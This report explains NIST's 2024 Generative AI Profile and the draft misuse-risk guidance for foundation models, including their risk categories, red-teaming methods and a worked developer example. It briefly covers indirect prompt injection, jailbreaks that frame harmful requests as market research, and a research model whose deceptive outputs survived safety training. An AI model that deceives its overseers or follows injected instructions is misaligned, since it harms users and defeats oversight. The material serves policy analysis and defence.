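# NIST's Generative AI Profile and Misuse-Risk Guidance: How US Federal Documents Carried AI Safety Research into Practice

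## What NIST guidance is and how research gets into it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurements, tools and standards, but it cannot license, inspect or fine the companies that use them. In July 2024 it published two documents that turn research on AI safety into advice for companies. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile, covers systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The other document, the misuse guidance, covers the deliberate use of powerful general-purpose models to cause harm. It was written by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST, and exists only as two public drafts, both titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024, 2025).

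Both documents are voluntary. Whether they change how anyone builds or tests AI is a separate question, and answering it requires a careful definition of what counts as evidence.

### Why it binds nobody, and why it spreads anyway

Both documents build on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a general scheme for handling the risks of AI. Congress told NIST to write such a scheme in 2020. NIST intended it for voluntary use by organisations of any size in any sector.

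The AI RMF also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation will bear to achieve its goals. Each organisation sets its own. One of the framework's outcomes is that a system's remaining risk stays within tolerance, but that limit is still the one the company chose. Two developers could follow the AI RMF fully and get identical test results, yet only one might release its model. NIST also says that the actions are not a checklist and that users may choose among them. It is therefore hard to say what "complying" with the AI RMF would mean, which becomes a practical problem once a law or contract refers to it.

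Companies use the guidance partly because it gives them a free structure for an AI policy, in a vocabulary that their customers and auditors may already know. NIST encourages this on its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which links to Japanese and Arabic translations, to "crosswalks" that match the framework's terms with those of other schemes, and to examples of organisations using it. The State Department wrote a human rights version. All of this is decent evidence that the framework has spread but weak evidence that AI systems got safer, and NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

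Voluntary guidance can also gain force when others adopt it. A legislature can give legal protection to companies that follow a named framework, or a government buyer can require its suppliers to follow it. The people who write NIST guidance have neither power, but legislatures and government buyers can use their wording.

### The four functions and the profile

The AI RMF sorts the work of risk management into four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

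- **Govern** covers the organisation itself: who answers for which decision, what training staff receive, which AI systems the organisation runs and how it retires them. It runs through the other three functions.
- **Map** means working out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it might hurt. By the end, the organisation should know enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
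- **Measure** means testing the system before release and regularly afterwards, and writing down the risks that nobody can or will measure.
- **Manage** means putting money and people onto the risks found, deciding whether development or release should proceed, and keeping a way to switch off a system that departs from its intended use.

Safety research has most to offer under the "measure" function, where the 2023 framework was thinnest. NIST listed a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness as an obstacle. It could tell companies to test for danger but had few settled methods to recommend. The 2024 documents are partly an attempt to supply such methods.

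A NIST "profile" applies the functions to one setting. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, and use the difference as a work plan. The Generative AI Profile is a cross-sectoral profile, which covers a technology or activity that many industries share, such as large language models (systems that produce text, like the one behind ChatGPT).

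NIST meant the AI RMF to change over time and is now rewriting it. A notice on the agency's *AI RMF 1.0* page cites a July 2025 plan in which the White House tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's technical staff write the guidance, but the sitting president can influence what it covers.

### The two tasks of Executive Order 14110

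The same was true of the 2024 documents. Both came out of the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to complete a set of tasks. These clauses placed the duty on the government and did not require developers to follow what NIST wrote.

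Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) is a single line, calling for a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST answered it with the Profile.

Section 4.1(a)(ii) called for guidelines to enable AI developers, especially those building "dual-use foundation models", to carry out red-teaming, including guidelines for assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of those models. It excluded AI used as a component of national security systems. NIST wrote the misuse guidance in response to this clause. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 then assigned similar work to the AI Safety Institute by name, and the institute cited both instructions in its second draft of the guidance.

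Red-teaming is structured testing in which a team attacks an AI system, often in a controlled setting, to find its flaws before somebody else does. The Biden Administration's definition covered discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse.

A dual-use foundation model, under the order, has to meet several conditions together. Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns from the raw data without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It works across a wide range of contexts. And it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

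- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model that refuses dangerous requests still meets the definition if it has the underlying ability. The definition also depends on size, so a small specialised model can be dangerous and still fall outside it, as the AI Safety Institute acknowledged in a footnote.

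NIST released the finished Profile and the first misuse draft on July 26, 2024, the 270th day. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, published in Tech Policy Press, called the release a "down-to-the-wire rollout".

### The AI Safety Institute and its consortium

NIST founded the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed, to continue the work the order had begun and, in NIST's description, to build the science needed for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. NIST also set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium so that outside organisations could take part. Membership extended beyond AI companies. For example, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, identified itself as a member in EPIC's comments on the misuse draft (2024). AISI wrote the misuse guidance, while NIST staff and guest researchers elsewhere in the agency wrote the Profile, with the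 Information Technology Laboratory as the contact. The two documents therefore may not read alike, although they share a parent framework and a deadline.

### Routes from research into the text

The order set the subjects and the deadline but left most of the content open. NIST drew much of that content from outside the agency, as it had for the AI RMF. That framework went through a public request for information in 2021, a concept paper, three workshops and two drafts before NIST released the final version in January 2023.

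For the Profile, NIST ran a public working group in an online workspace. The group covered only four topics: governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of media came from), testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents. NIST acknowledged that the suggested actions mostly address those four, so even strong research on other topics was harder to get in. NIST also set aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems and limited the Profile to risks that already had an empirical evidence base, so a published experiment was almost enough to qualify a risk for inclusion.

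Research entered the misuse guidance through public comment. NIST credited feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society when it announced the second draft in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. One set of comments came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford. Schuett, Williams and colleagues mention in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which shares the draft's title, that they had already commented on the draft Profile and on NIST's tasks under the order. The same researchers therefore had several chances to influence NIST's guidance. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. That may well be true, but it is the coalition's own account, and when dozens of people comment on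 one draft, several can request the same change and each later claim credit for it.

Citation is the easiest route to trace. In the endnotes to its first draft, the AI Safety Institute cites a RAND report on securing model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), academic work on setting risk thresholds, and test sets for hazardous knowledge. It also lists examples of safeguards against misuse: removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, flagging suspicious use with software, and limiting who gets access. In an appendix to the second draft, the institute called the measures in a similar list "mitigations" instead.

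Many of the endnotes cite documents that AI companies wrote. Some are frontier safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind in 2024. Others are system cards, such as OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4, which describe the testing and safeguards of a particular model.

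### Four degrees of uptake

Whether the people who build and buy AI use NIST's documents is harder to establish, because "using" a document can mean very different things. We can separate four degrees of use, illustrated here with invented examples.

**The document is cited.** A developer called Larkfield publishes a safety framework with a footnote saying that the misuse guidance informed it. That footnote is enough evidence for this degree, but it takes little effort to add, and Larkfield could include it even if nobody there had read past the first page. The citation's placement is more informative than its existence, since a reference attached to a specific testing rule is stronger evidence than one in a list of twenty.

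**Another document uses its structure or vocabulary.** For example, a hospital group might organize its chatbot's risk register under the Profile's headings. Comparing the two texts can show this if they share features that are unlikely to have come from anywhere else. The word "confabulation" is better evidence than "red-teaming", which is too common to prove anything, because NIST chose "confabulation" in the Profile where most people say "hallucination".

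**Its method is adopted.** Larkfield used to check its models for biological weapons knowledge with multiple-choice questions. After reading the misuse guidance, it runs an experiment in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with and without the model's help. The evidence of adoption is a description of the test detailed enough to compare with the guidance, and a record of what Larkfield did before. A statement that its evaluations are "aligned with NIST" would not be nearly enough.

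**A decision changes.** In Larkfield's experiment, the model helps novices more than the limit the company had set on NIST's advice allows, so Larkfield postpones the release by three months to add safeguards. Showing that the advice changed the decision requires a record of the reasons, such as board minutes, a dated public explanation or testimony, and some reason to think Larkfield would otherwise have gone ahead. Companies have little reason to publish such records, so a lack of public cases at this degree is only modest evidence that there are none.

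The degrees don't have to occur in order. A company can copy a method without citing its source, and a state legislature can name a document in a law without changing how any model is tested.

### Resemblance does not show which came first

A developer's policy can resemble the AI Safety Institute's (AISI's) guidance without being based on it. Suppose that Larkfield's 2025 framework lists the ways malicious people might misuse its models, and that the list looks much like what AISI recommends. When AISI suggested in July 2024 that developers document such a list, its endnote cited the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company called Magic. Those policies came first, and AISI was at least partly writing down what some developers already did. If a developer follows the "NIST method" in 2025, the most likely source may be its own 2023 policy. The same RAND report may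 also have influenced both the company's security staff and AISI's guidance.

Dates settle some of these cases. It is reasonable to infer that NIST influenced a company's policy if an earlier version lacked a feature, NIST then published guidance containing it, and the next version added it with a citation to NIST at that passage. If the feature was in the policy before July 2024, it cannot have come from the misuse guidance. The guidance could at most have helped keep it there or spread it to companies that had no such policy.

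## The Generative AI Profile: twelve risks and a list of suggested actions

Comparing dated versions also shows how NIST revised its own text. NIST published a draft of the Generative AI Profile in April 2024 and accepted comments until June 2. Its Editorial Review Board approved the final version on July 25. Between the two versions, NIST removed about half of the suggested actions, renamed several risks, and changed the substance of some of the remaining actions.

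### From the working group to the final text

In the draft, NIST credited its public working group with identifying the twelve risks. The group was limited to four topics, including content provenance, and this shows in the final tables, where NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses. Roughly a third of the actions are tagged "information integrity", which concerns false and misleading content and includes most of the provenance work. Only four are tagged for environmental impacts. These counts reflect the group's focus on provenance rather than electricity, so they are not a ranking of the risks. The tables cover only 49 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. NIST left open whether it would add the others later, and its catalogue record for the Profile, updated in April 2026, still describes the July 2024 text.

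Every suggested action has an identifier. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action under subcategory 1.3 of the govern function. The prefixes MP, MS and MG stand for map, measure and manage.

Some of the edits weakened the text. One action in NIST's draft was to disclose the use of generative AI to end users. The nearest equivalent in the final version, MP-5.1-003, is to "consider" disclosing it in relevant contexts. The draft also had companies put audit clauses in their supplier contracts. Under GV-6.1-006 in the final version, the clauses only have to let the company "evaluate" a supplier's processes and standards, and NIST replaced "audit" with milder words in several other places. At least one edit looks like a mistake. An action to "disclose" interactions with AI systems to users became an action to "document" them to users, which doesn't quite make sense.

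Other edits strengthened the text by adding three suggested actions unlike any in the draft's govern tables. Under NIST's final govern tables, a company should plan tests for weapons and cyberattack capabilities before it develops highly capable models (GV-1.3-003), have a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007), and involve national security professionals where a system may raise national security risks (GV-2.1-004).

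NIST also removed the draft's example of a model that researchers had taught to give deceptive outputs, and that kept giving them after the researchers applied standard safety techniques. From the definition of one risk, "human-AI configuration", it cut the mention of mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. These removals fit NIST's decision to exclude speculative risks, although researchers had already run the deception experiment.

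### How many actions there are

The final list has 212 suggested actions, with 58 under govern, 39 under map, 72 under measure and 43 under manage. NIST numbers every action but prints no total, so this figure comes from adding them up. Cleary Gottlieb's *NIST’s New Generative AI Profile* (2024) correctly puts the total at more than 200, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* incorrectly gives over 400.

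The larger figure probably comes from the draft, where the tables were much longer:

| | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final |
|---|---|---|
| Govern actions | 122 | 58 |
| Map actions, up to subcategory 3.4 | 46 | 21 |
| Pages taken up by the action tables | 52 | 35 |

If NIST cut the remaining tables at the same rate, the draft had about 450 actions. This estimate is consistent with "over 400", so Davis Wright Tremaine may have taken that figure from the draft.

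The cut was at least partly deliberate, since NIST had asked commenters whether it could combine or condense some of the actions. Under the subcategory on documenting risks and impacts (GOVERN 4.2), 14 actions became three.

### The twelve risks

NIST had also asked whether to sort the twelve risks into technical, misuse and societal ones. It instead listed them alphabetically, which avoids implying an order of priority. A footnote presents the three categories as one possible scheme, derived in part from the UK's International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

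| Group in the footnote | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
| Technical | Dangerous, violent, or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime, hateful or stereotyping material |
| Technical | Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, outputs that are too uniform |
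| Technical | Value chain and component integration | Third-party data, models and software that nobody has vetted or can trace |
| Misuse | CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Misuse | Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, unjustified distrust of it, emotional entanglement with it |
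| Misuse | Information integrity | False or misleading content at scale, whether deliberate or not |
| Misuse | Information security | AI-assisted hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Misuse | Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Societal | Environmental impacts | Energy use and carbon emissions from training and running models |
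| Societal | Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets |
| All three | Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, and inferences about people that they never disclosed |

The technical risks can arise without anyone intending harm. Image generators, for example, underrepresent women and racial minorities in pictures of CEOs and judges. Homogenization is a less familiar problem. Training a model too heavily on AI-generated data can cause "model collapse", in which unusual data points vanish from its outputs. Many applications also rely on a few foundation models, so a flaw in one can spread widely and be hard to trace.

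In July 2024, the evidence for misuse risks was strongest in information security. NIST cites reports that language models could already find some software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Attackers can also target AI systems through indirect prompt injection, where they hide instructions in material the system is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, and the system then follows them. Security researchers had used this technique to steal data and run malicious code on someone else's machine. By contrast, NIST reports that recent studies had found AI gave minimal help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine gives.

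NIST's evidence on environmental impacts is thinner. It cites a "current" estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between New York and San Francisco, but the estimate comes from a 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues. NIST acknowledges that there is no agreed method for estimating these impacts.

The footnote oddly files over-reliance on a chatbot under misuse. NIST probably wrote it with the draft's definitions in mind, since human-AI configuration in the draft included "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans". The footnote also still uses the April name for one of the risks, "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations".

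### From a risk to an action: confabulation

NIST defines confabulation, one of the profile's twelve risks, as the confident presentation of false or erroneous content, including outputs that contradict the user's prompt or the system's own earlier statements. Language models confabulate because they predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training data, and a likely continuation isn't always true. In the draft, NIST denied that confabulation was an inherent flaw of language models. In the final version, three months later, it called confabulation a "natural result" of how developers design generative models.

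NIST's example of harm from confabulation is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to summarize patient records. It looks up the 18 suggested actions tagged for confabulation and picks four.

- **GV-1.3-002** sits under the subcategory on matching the level of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance. The hospital sets a minimum standard of performance, which the system must meet before anyone approves its use.
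- **MS-2.5-003** belongs to the subcategory on showing that a system is valid and reliable. Staff check the sources and citations in the system's outputs, both before launch and afterwards.
- **MS-2.13-001** concerns whether the tests themselves work. The hospital estimates the error in its own measurements and shows that its metric has construct validity, meaning that it captures the thing the hospital cares about.
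- **MG-3.2-009** comes under the monitoring of pre-trained models. If performance falls outside the limits the hospital has set, it retrains the model or stops using it.

The hospital might decide that at most one summary in 200 may contain a falsehood that could change a patient's treatment. Two doctors then compare a sample of summaries with the original records. If they often disagree about which falsehoods are serious, the measured error rate is unreliable, and the hospital has to define "serious" more clearly before continuing. After launch, the doctors keep sampling, and the hospital withdraws the system if the rate reaches one in 50.

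This process is reasonable, and the four actions do lead to it. NIST supplied the order of the steps and a reminder to question the metric, but the hospital had to set the limit, choose the sample and the two doctors, and define a serious error.

Two of the most obvious defences against confabulation are comparing outputs with known facts (MP-2.3-001) and using fact-checking techniques (MP-2.3-003). NIST tagged both under information integrity only, so a hospital that searched by the confabulation tag would miss them.

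### Actions that give a procedure and actions that name a goal

Some of the 212 actions are specific enough for a team to act on. MS-2.11-002, on bias, is probably the most detailed. A company following it measures how well its system performs for different demographic groups and red-teams the system with prompts that give little context (NIST's examples are "leader" and "bad guys"). It can also sample real traffic and have people mark the outputs that denigrate a group. If the system feeds into a decision with a fixed set of outcomes, such as whether to interview a job applicant, the company applies a fairness metric such as demographic parity. Demographic parity holds when every group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate.

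A few other suggested actions are nearly as concrete. In GV-4.3-002, NIST lists nine fields for an incident report, including the date, the impact and the people affected. In MS-2.7-007, it names attacks for a red team to try, including prompt injection, data poisoning (tampering with the training data), membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and "sponge examples" (inputs that make a system waste computing power). In MS-1.3-003, which is one sentence long, NIST suggests that the people who run a red-teaming exercise should not be directly involved in developing the same model, and an outsider could check whether they were.

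Many more actions only name a goal. Under MS-2.6-007, a company should "regularly evaluate" whether people can get around a system's safety measures, but it decides how often to test, how hard its testers try, and how many successful attempts are too many. Under GV-1.3-007, it should have a plan to halt a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". In GV-1.3-006, NIST gives some examples of what might be unacceptable, such as severe harm that is already occurring, but no threshold that a company could test against. None of the 212 actions specifies a sample size, a number of testers or a pass mark.

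The detailed actions are mostly about bias, security attacks and provenance, while those about weapons mostly just state goals. MS-1.1-005 is an extreme case. In it, NIST suggests that companies evaluate "novel methods and technologies" for measuring risks that include CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities, which in effect leaves them with an open research problem. NIST acknowledges in the same document that the science of AI measurement and safety is "generally immature".

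### The testing methods in Appendix A

Most of the Profile's discussion of research methods is in Appendix A, where NIST sets out what it took from the working group's four topics.

The Generative AI Profile bluntly criticizes existing tests. Developers often report that a model has passed a professional licensing exam or done well at a video game, but NIST warns that such results do not guarantee that the model is valid or reliable in that domain. Exams for humans are based on the assumption that someone who can answer the questions can also do the related work, which may not be true of a model. NIST has a similar doubt about jailbreaking (writing prompts that get past a system's controls) as a test. Successful jailbreaks prove that failures are possible, but they do not show how often the system fails in ordinary use.

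Results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can depend on how the tester words a prompt, and people use the systems in far more settings than any benchmark covers. NIST also notes in the Profile that some common test sets contain wrong answers. Under MS-2.11-001, a company that uses a benchmark to measure bias should document whether the test questions could have been in the training data, because a model that has seen the questions may do well from memory.

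NIST's remedy is to add what it calls structured public feedback. The least formal kind is participatory engagement, which includes focus groups, small user studies and surveys. Companies mostly use it early in development. In field testing, which is more demanding, a company recreates the conditions in which people will use the system and observes what they do with its outputs, sometimes in a randomized experiment. With enough users, it can estimate how likely a harm is in practice, which a benchmark can't do. NIST says organisations should follow the rules for research on human subjects when collecting this feedback, including informed consent and payment.

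Red-teaming is the remaining form, and NIST describes several ways to staff it. Members of the public bring their own experience and work best in large groups, while experts bring knowledge of a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity. Where experts are hard to recruit, a few of them can check or rewrite prompts written by members of the public. An AI system can also carry out part of the attack alongside people, which may cost less, though NIST expects humans and AI systems to be good at finding different harms. NIST advises analyzing red-team results further before using them to make decisions. This is sensible because the quality of the results depends on who was on the team, and a team that finds nothing may have lacked the skill to break the system.

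NIST describes several techniques for tracking the provenance of content. A watermark is a visible or hidden signal that the developer builds into the content. Metadata is a record attached to the content that can give its creator, date and later changes. A digital fingerprint identifies a file by its own features. None of these is fully reliable, so under MS-2.7-005 a company measures how often its method flags genuine content as synthetic and how often it misses synthetic content. Under MS-1.1-003 it breaks such results down by demographic group. This is useful because a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues, listed in NIST's references, found that software for detecting AI-written text is biased against non-native English speakers.

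Incident disclosure gets the least attention in the profile. In July 2024, no formal channel existed for reporting AI incidents. Several public databases collected them, but their criteria for including cases were ad hoc, and some used the amount of media coverage. NIST suggests that organisations log incidents, share what they learn, and consider writing guidelines for public reporting.

### Whether the list is too broad to guide a developer

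The list doesn't rank its actions, so a developer about to release a model can't tell from it what to do first. Actions on carbon offsets, supplier contracts, watermark detectors and biological weapons all appear in the same format and with the same apparent weight. NIST tried to address this in the draft by marking some subcategories with an asterisk as "foundational", the minimum set for managing generative AI risk. But 93 of the 122 govern actions fell under marked subcategories. NIST dropped the asterisks from the final version without adding another ranking.

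One defence of the profile's breadth is that a cross-sectoral document has to serve a bank that rents a chatbot as well as the company that trained the underlying model. NIST says that not every action applies to everyone. It labels each table with the tasks it concerns, such as development, deployment or procurement, and lets organisations decide which actions fit their uses. On its website, NIST also describes the actions as ones to align with an organisation's goals and priorities. On this view, NIST did not intend any company to carry out all 212 actions.

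That answer works well for the hospital, which can quickly discard most of the list. It works less well for a company that trains frontier models, which still has to work out how to carry out the actions that apply, and the ones that matter most for dangerous capabilities are among the vaguest. The Profile also has the same compliance problem as the AI RMF, because two developers could choose almost entirely different actions and both claim to have followed it. This became a legal question once Texas named the Profile in a statute that gives companies a defence for complying. Davis Wright Tremaine had already suggested that adopting NIST's practices might help companies defend themselves against claims of negligence, bias or copyright infringement.

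Some users deal with the list's length by translating it into a system they already have. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* matches the Profile's identifiers to those in the 2026 version of its catalogue of security and privacy controls. For example, GV-1.1-001, on following applicable law, "intersects with" control CPL-01, meaning that the two overlap but are not the same. A company that already uses the catalogue can then treat much of the Profile as additions to controls it has in place. The mapping is good evidence that other people use the Profile's structure, but it provides no evidence about testing, because a company could fill in every row without running an experiment on a model.

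## The misuse guidance: seven objectives and two public drafts

A company that trains frontier models will find the misuse guidance (NIST AI 800-1) easier to act on than the Profile. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote it mainly for a model's initial developer and arranged it roughly in the order that developer would do the work. The second draft, from January 2025, has 20 practices under seven objectives, while the Profile lists 212 actions without ranking them.

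The scope is also narrower. AISI addresses only deliberate misuse, not accidents, and only when it endangers "public safety", a term it extends to national and economic security. Its examples are weapons development, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent.

### Objectives, practices, recommendations and documentation

AISI's guidance has four layers. An objective is an outcome to aim for, such as measuring the misuse risk of a planned release. A practice is something a developer can do to achieve it, such as red-teaming its safeguards. Recommendations are the details that often determine whether a practice works. For example, a red team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. Documentation is the record an outsider could use to check whether the developer did the work. For a red-team exercise, it includes the goal, the team's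 expertise, time and access, and a summary of the results.

The documentation lists are important for checking whether a company followed the guidance, and the Profile's tables have no equivalent. A developer may replace any practice with its own, but AISI suggests that it then keep similarly detailed records and explain why the alternative works at least as well. The developer still judges what is "appropriate and proportionate", but it should record a reason that others can examine.

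### One model taken through the seven objectives

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, is planning a large model called Heron. Customers will send requests to Heron through an API, and the model will stay on Larkfield's servers.

Work on the first objective, identifying potential misuse risk, starts before training. Larkfield forecasts what Heron will be able to do by studying "proxy models", models already in use with similar capabilities. It picks its own previous model and a popular rival, then collects evidence on how people have misused them and how well their safeguards worked. It also records how Heron will differ from both, because the forecast becomes less certain as the differences grow.

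Larkfield then writes threat profiles, each naming an actor, the chain of tasks that actor has to complete, the tasks where the model would help, and the resulting harm. One profile describes a ransomware gang with ordinary skills and off-the-shelf tools. The gang has to research a company and its staff, trick somebody into letting it in, lock the company's files and collect a ransom. Larkfield expects Heron to help mostly with the research.

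For each profile, Larkfield estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. AISI gives a worked example in its cyber appendix. If a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can attempt 25% more attacks, because 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. The risk from that capability is then 25% of the harm such attacks already cause.

Larkfield also has to allow for the tools that criminals already have. Suppose an attack takes ten days without any AI, including two days of research. If other models have already cut the research to one day, an attack takes nine days now and would take eight if Heron did all the research. The gang could then attempt 9/8 as many attacks, or 12.5% more, which is half the increase Larkfield would calculate if it ignored the other models. If these attacks currently cost their victims $400 million a year, Heron's marginal risk is $50 million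 a year. AISI warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple. Each extra target may be harder to break into than the last, which would lower the figure, or faster attacks may attract more attackers, which would raise it.

The second objective is to plan. Larkfield decides in advance which mitigations each capability would call for. If Heron turns out to be good at researching people, for instance, Larkfield will monitor for bulk requests about a company's staff. It writes down why it thinks this is adequate and what it will do if later tests suggest otherwise.

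The third objective, protecting the model from unauthorized access, applies only "if necessary". Larkfield needs it because its monitoring works only while Heron stays on its servers, and a thief with the weights could run the model elsewhere. AISI distinguishes unauthorized access from misuse by a customer with legitimate access, which the other objectives cover. Larkfield hires testers to attack its systems, considers what a dishonest employee could do, and requires two people to approve any access to the weights. AISI is unusually firm that a company should develop a model that relies on confidentiality only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of a break-in, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises.

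Next, Larkfield measures the risk. AISI recommends starting with cheap automated tests, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to more precise tests if the results are inconclusive or worrying. Testers should get the best performance they can from the model by improving the prompts, connecting it to other software or training it further. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the company should allow for that when interpreting the results.

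Heron does well on the inexpensive tests, so Larkfield runs an uplift study in which two groups research fictional companies. The group with existing tools takes a day, and the group that also has Heron takes half a day. An attack would therefore take 8.5 days instead of nine, which is about 6% faster, so Larkfield lowers its estimate.

A red team then tries to get the same help from Heron with its safeguards switched on. AISI suggests giving such a team a clear goal, a measure of success and a reason to try hard. If the team works on a stand-in for the real misuse, the stand-in should be at least as easy, because a team that fails at a harder task might still succeed at the real one. Larkfield's red team succeeds by presenting its requests as market research, so the company can't count on its safeguards to reduce the 6%.

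The fifth objective covers mitigation and the decision to release. Larkfield's board will tolerate an increase of up to 10% in this kind of attack, so 6% looks acceptable. But AISI recommends considering a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk a company measures before release and the risk the model may pose afterwards. Attackers keep learning after a release, and a two-week test can't capture that. Larkfield assumes that the true figure could be twice what it measured, or 12%, which is over the limit. It postpones the general release, improves its monitoring, offers Heron to a small group of existing business customers, and has the red team try again. It also records the basis for the decision. The 10% limit and the doubling are Larkfield's own choices, because AISI gives no figures for them.

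The sixth objective is to monitor for misuse after release and respond to it. Software scans Heron's traffic and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers, which saves money and protects most users' privacy. Larkfield decides who will handle incidents and considers holding drills. It also opens a channel for reports from the public and its own staff, promises not to sue outside researchers who test the model in good faith, and pays them for the flaws they find.

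The last objective is disclosure. Larkfield publishes a report on its tests, safeguards and how it made its decisions, and updates it with each major version of the model. It shares its threat profiles with other developers where that is safe and reports verified misuse to incident databases. AISI accepts that some details should go only to a limited group, such as national security authorities.

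### Seven difficulties

Larkfield's figures look more precise than they could be in practice, and AISI lists seven reasons for caution. Some concern the forecast, since developers can't anticipate every use of a general-purpose foundation model. Its capabilities are also hard to predict from the amount of data, computing power or parameters. The model is only one element of the risk, because an attacker may also need equipment, materials or a way of distributing a weapon. Controls on those materials may matter much more than anything the developer does.

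Testing is also difficult because a company may lack the time, infrastructure or niche skills of a real attacker, and a fully realistic test may be dangerous or unethical. Expertise is scarce, particularly on chemical and biological weapons, where people with the relevant information may guard it closely.

Test results may also fail to generalize to the real world. AISI's example is a false alarm, in which an inexpensive benchmark suggests a dangerous ability that more realistic testing doesn't confirm. In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, however, AISI worries more about false negatives. It advises developers to minimize them and to err on the side of caution when results conflict. This is reasonable given how severe the harm could be, but it means that developers can't apply one standard of evidence to every threat profile.

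Safeguards are also often brittle. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords the request or adds text to it, and there are few ways to test whether a safeguard is adequate in real conditions. AISI's July 2024 draft listed only the lack of testing methods, and the January 2025 draft added the point about brittleness. The main types of safeguard have changed little since. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, covers data filtering, further training, monitoring and access control, and discusses the limitations of each. AISI had included all four in its list of example mitigations.

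### What AISI added in January 2025

NIST announced five main changes in the second draft: more detail on evaluating models, appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, more emphasis on marginal risk, better treatment of open models, and advice for the rest of the supply chain.

The new appendix on evaluation describes tests by their setting, how they are graded, how much of the task the model does alone, what conclusions they support, and how closely they resemble the misuse. Some tests are a close match, such as an authorized attempt to break into a real computer system, while others are easier than the misuse. The easier tests are useful for ruling out danger, because a model that can't find security flaws in a short piece of code probably can't find them in a large program.

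This shortcut can fail for chemical and biological risks. In the appendix on those risks, AISI says that easier tasks often have limited value because the best models already match human experts on them. A developer of a frontier model may therefore have to go straight to the expensive tests. AISI mentions one cheaper option, comparing the new model with an older one that has already been through laboratory studies. If the new model does much worse on related questions, its risk is probably manageable. This comparison mainly helps companies behind the frontier.

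Much of that appendix covers how to divide the work between companies and the government. A developer understands its model, while government agencies have information about threats and past incidents that they can't always share widely. AISI suggests that agencies supply threat profiles and developers test against them. The appendix also sorts capabilities by how much legitimate use they have. Help with reviewing scientific literature has many legitimate uses and might require only basic identity checks and monitoring. AISI suggests highly restricted access to help with evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which has almost no legitimate use.

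In the cyber appendix, AISI separates three ways a model could increase harm. It could let attackers attempt more attacks by automating their work, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or enable more people to attack. Heron's effect on research time is an example of automation. For rare, very harmful attacks, AISI suggests the more traditional method of multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood.

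The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft already included the idea of marginal risk, though the announcement suggests it was newer. That draft recommended estimating how much a model would help an attacker compared with other available resources. The second draft added the term "marginal risk" to the scope, limiting the whole document to the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. A developer can now argue that a capability falls outside the guidance if rival models already offer it. How well anyone can measure the additional risk depends on uplift studies.

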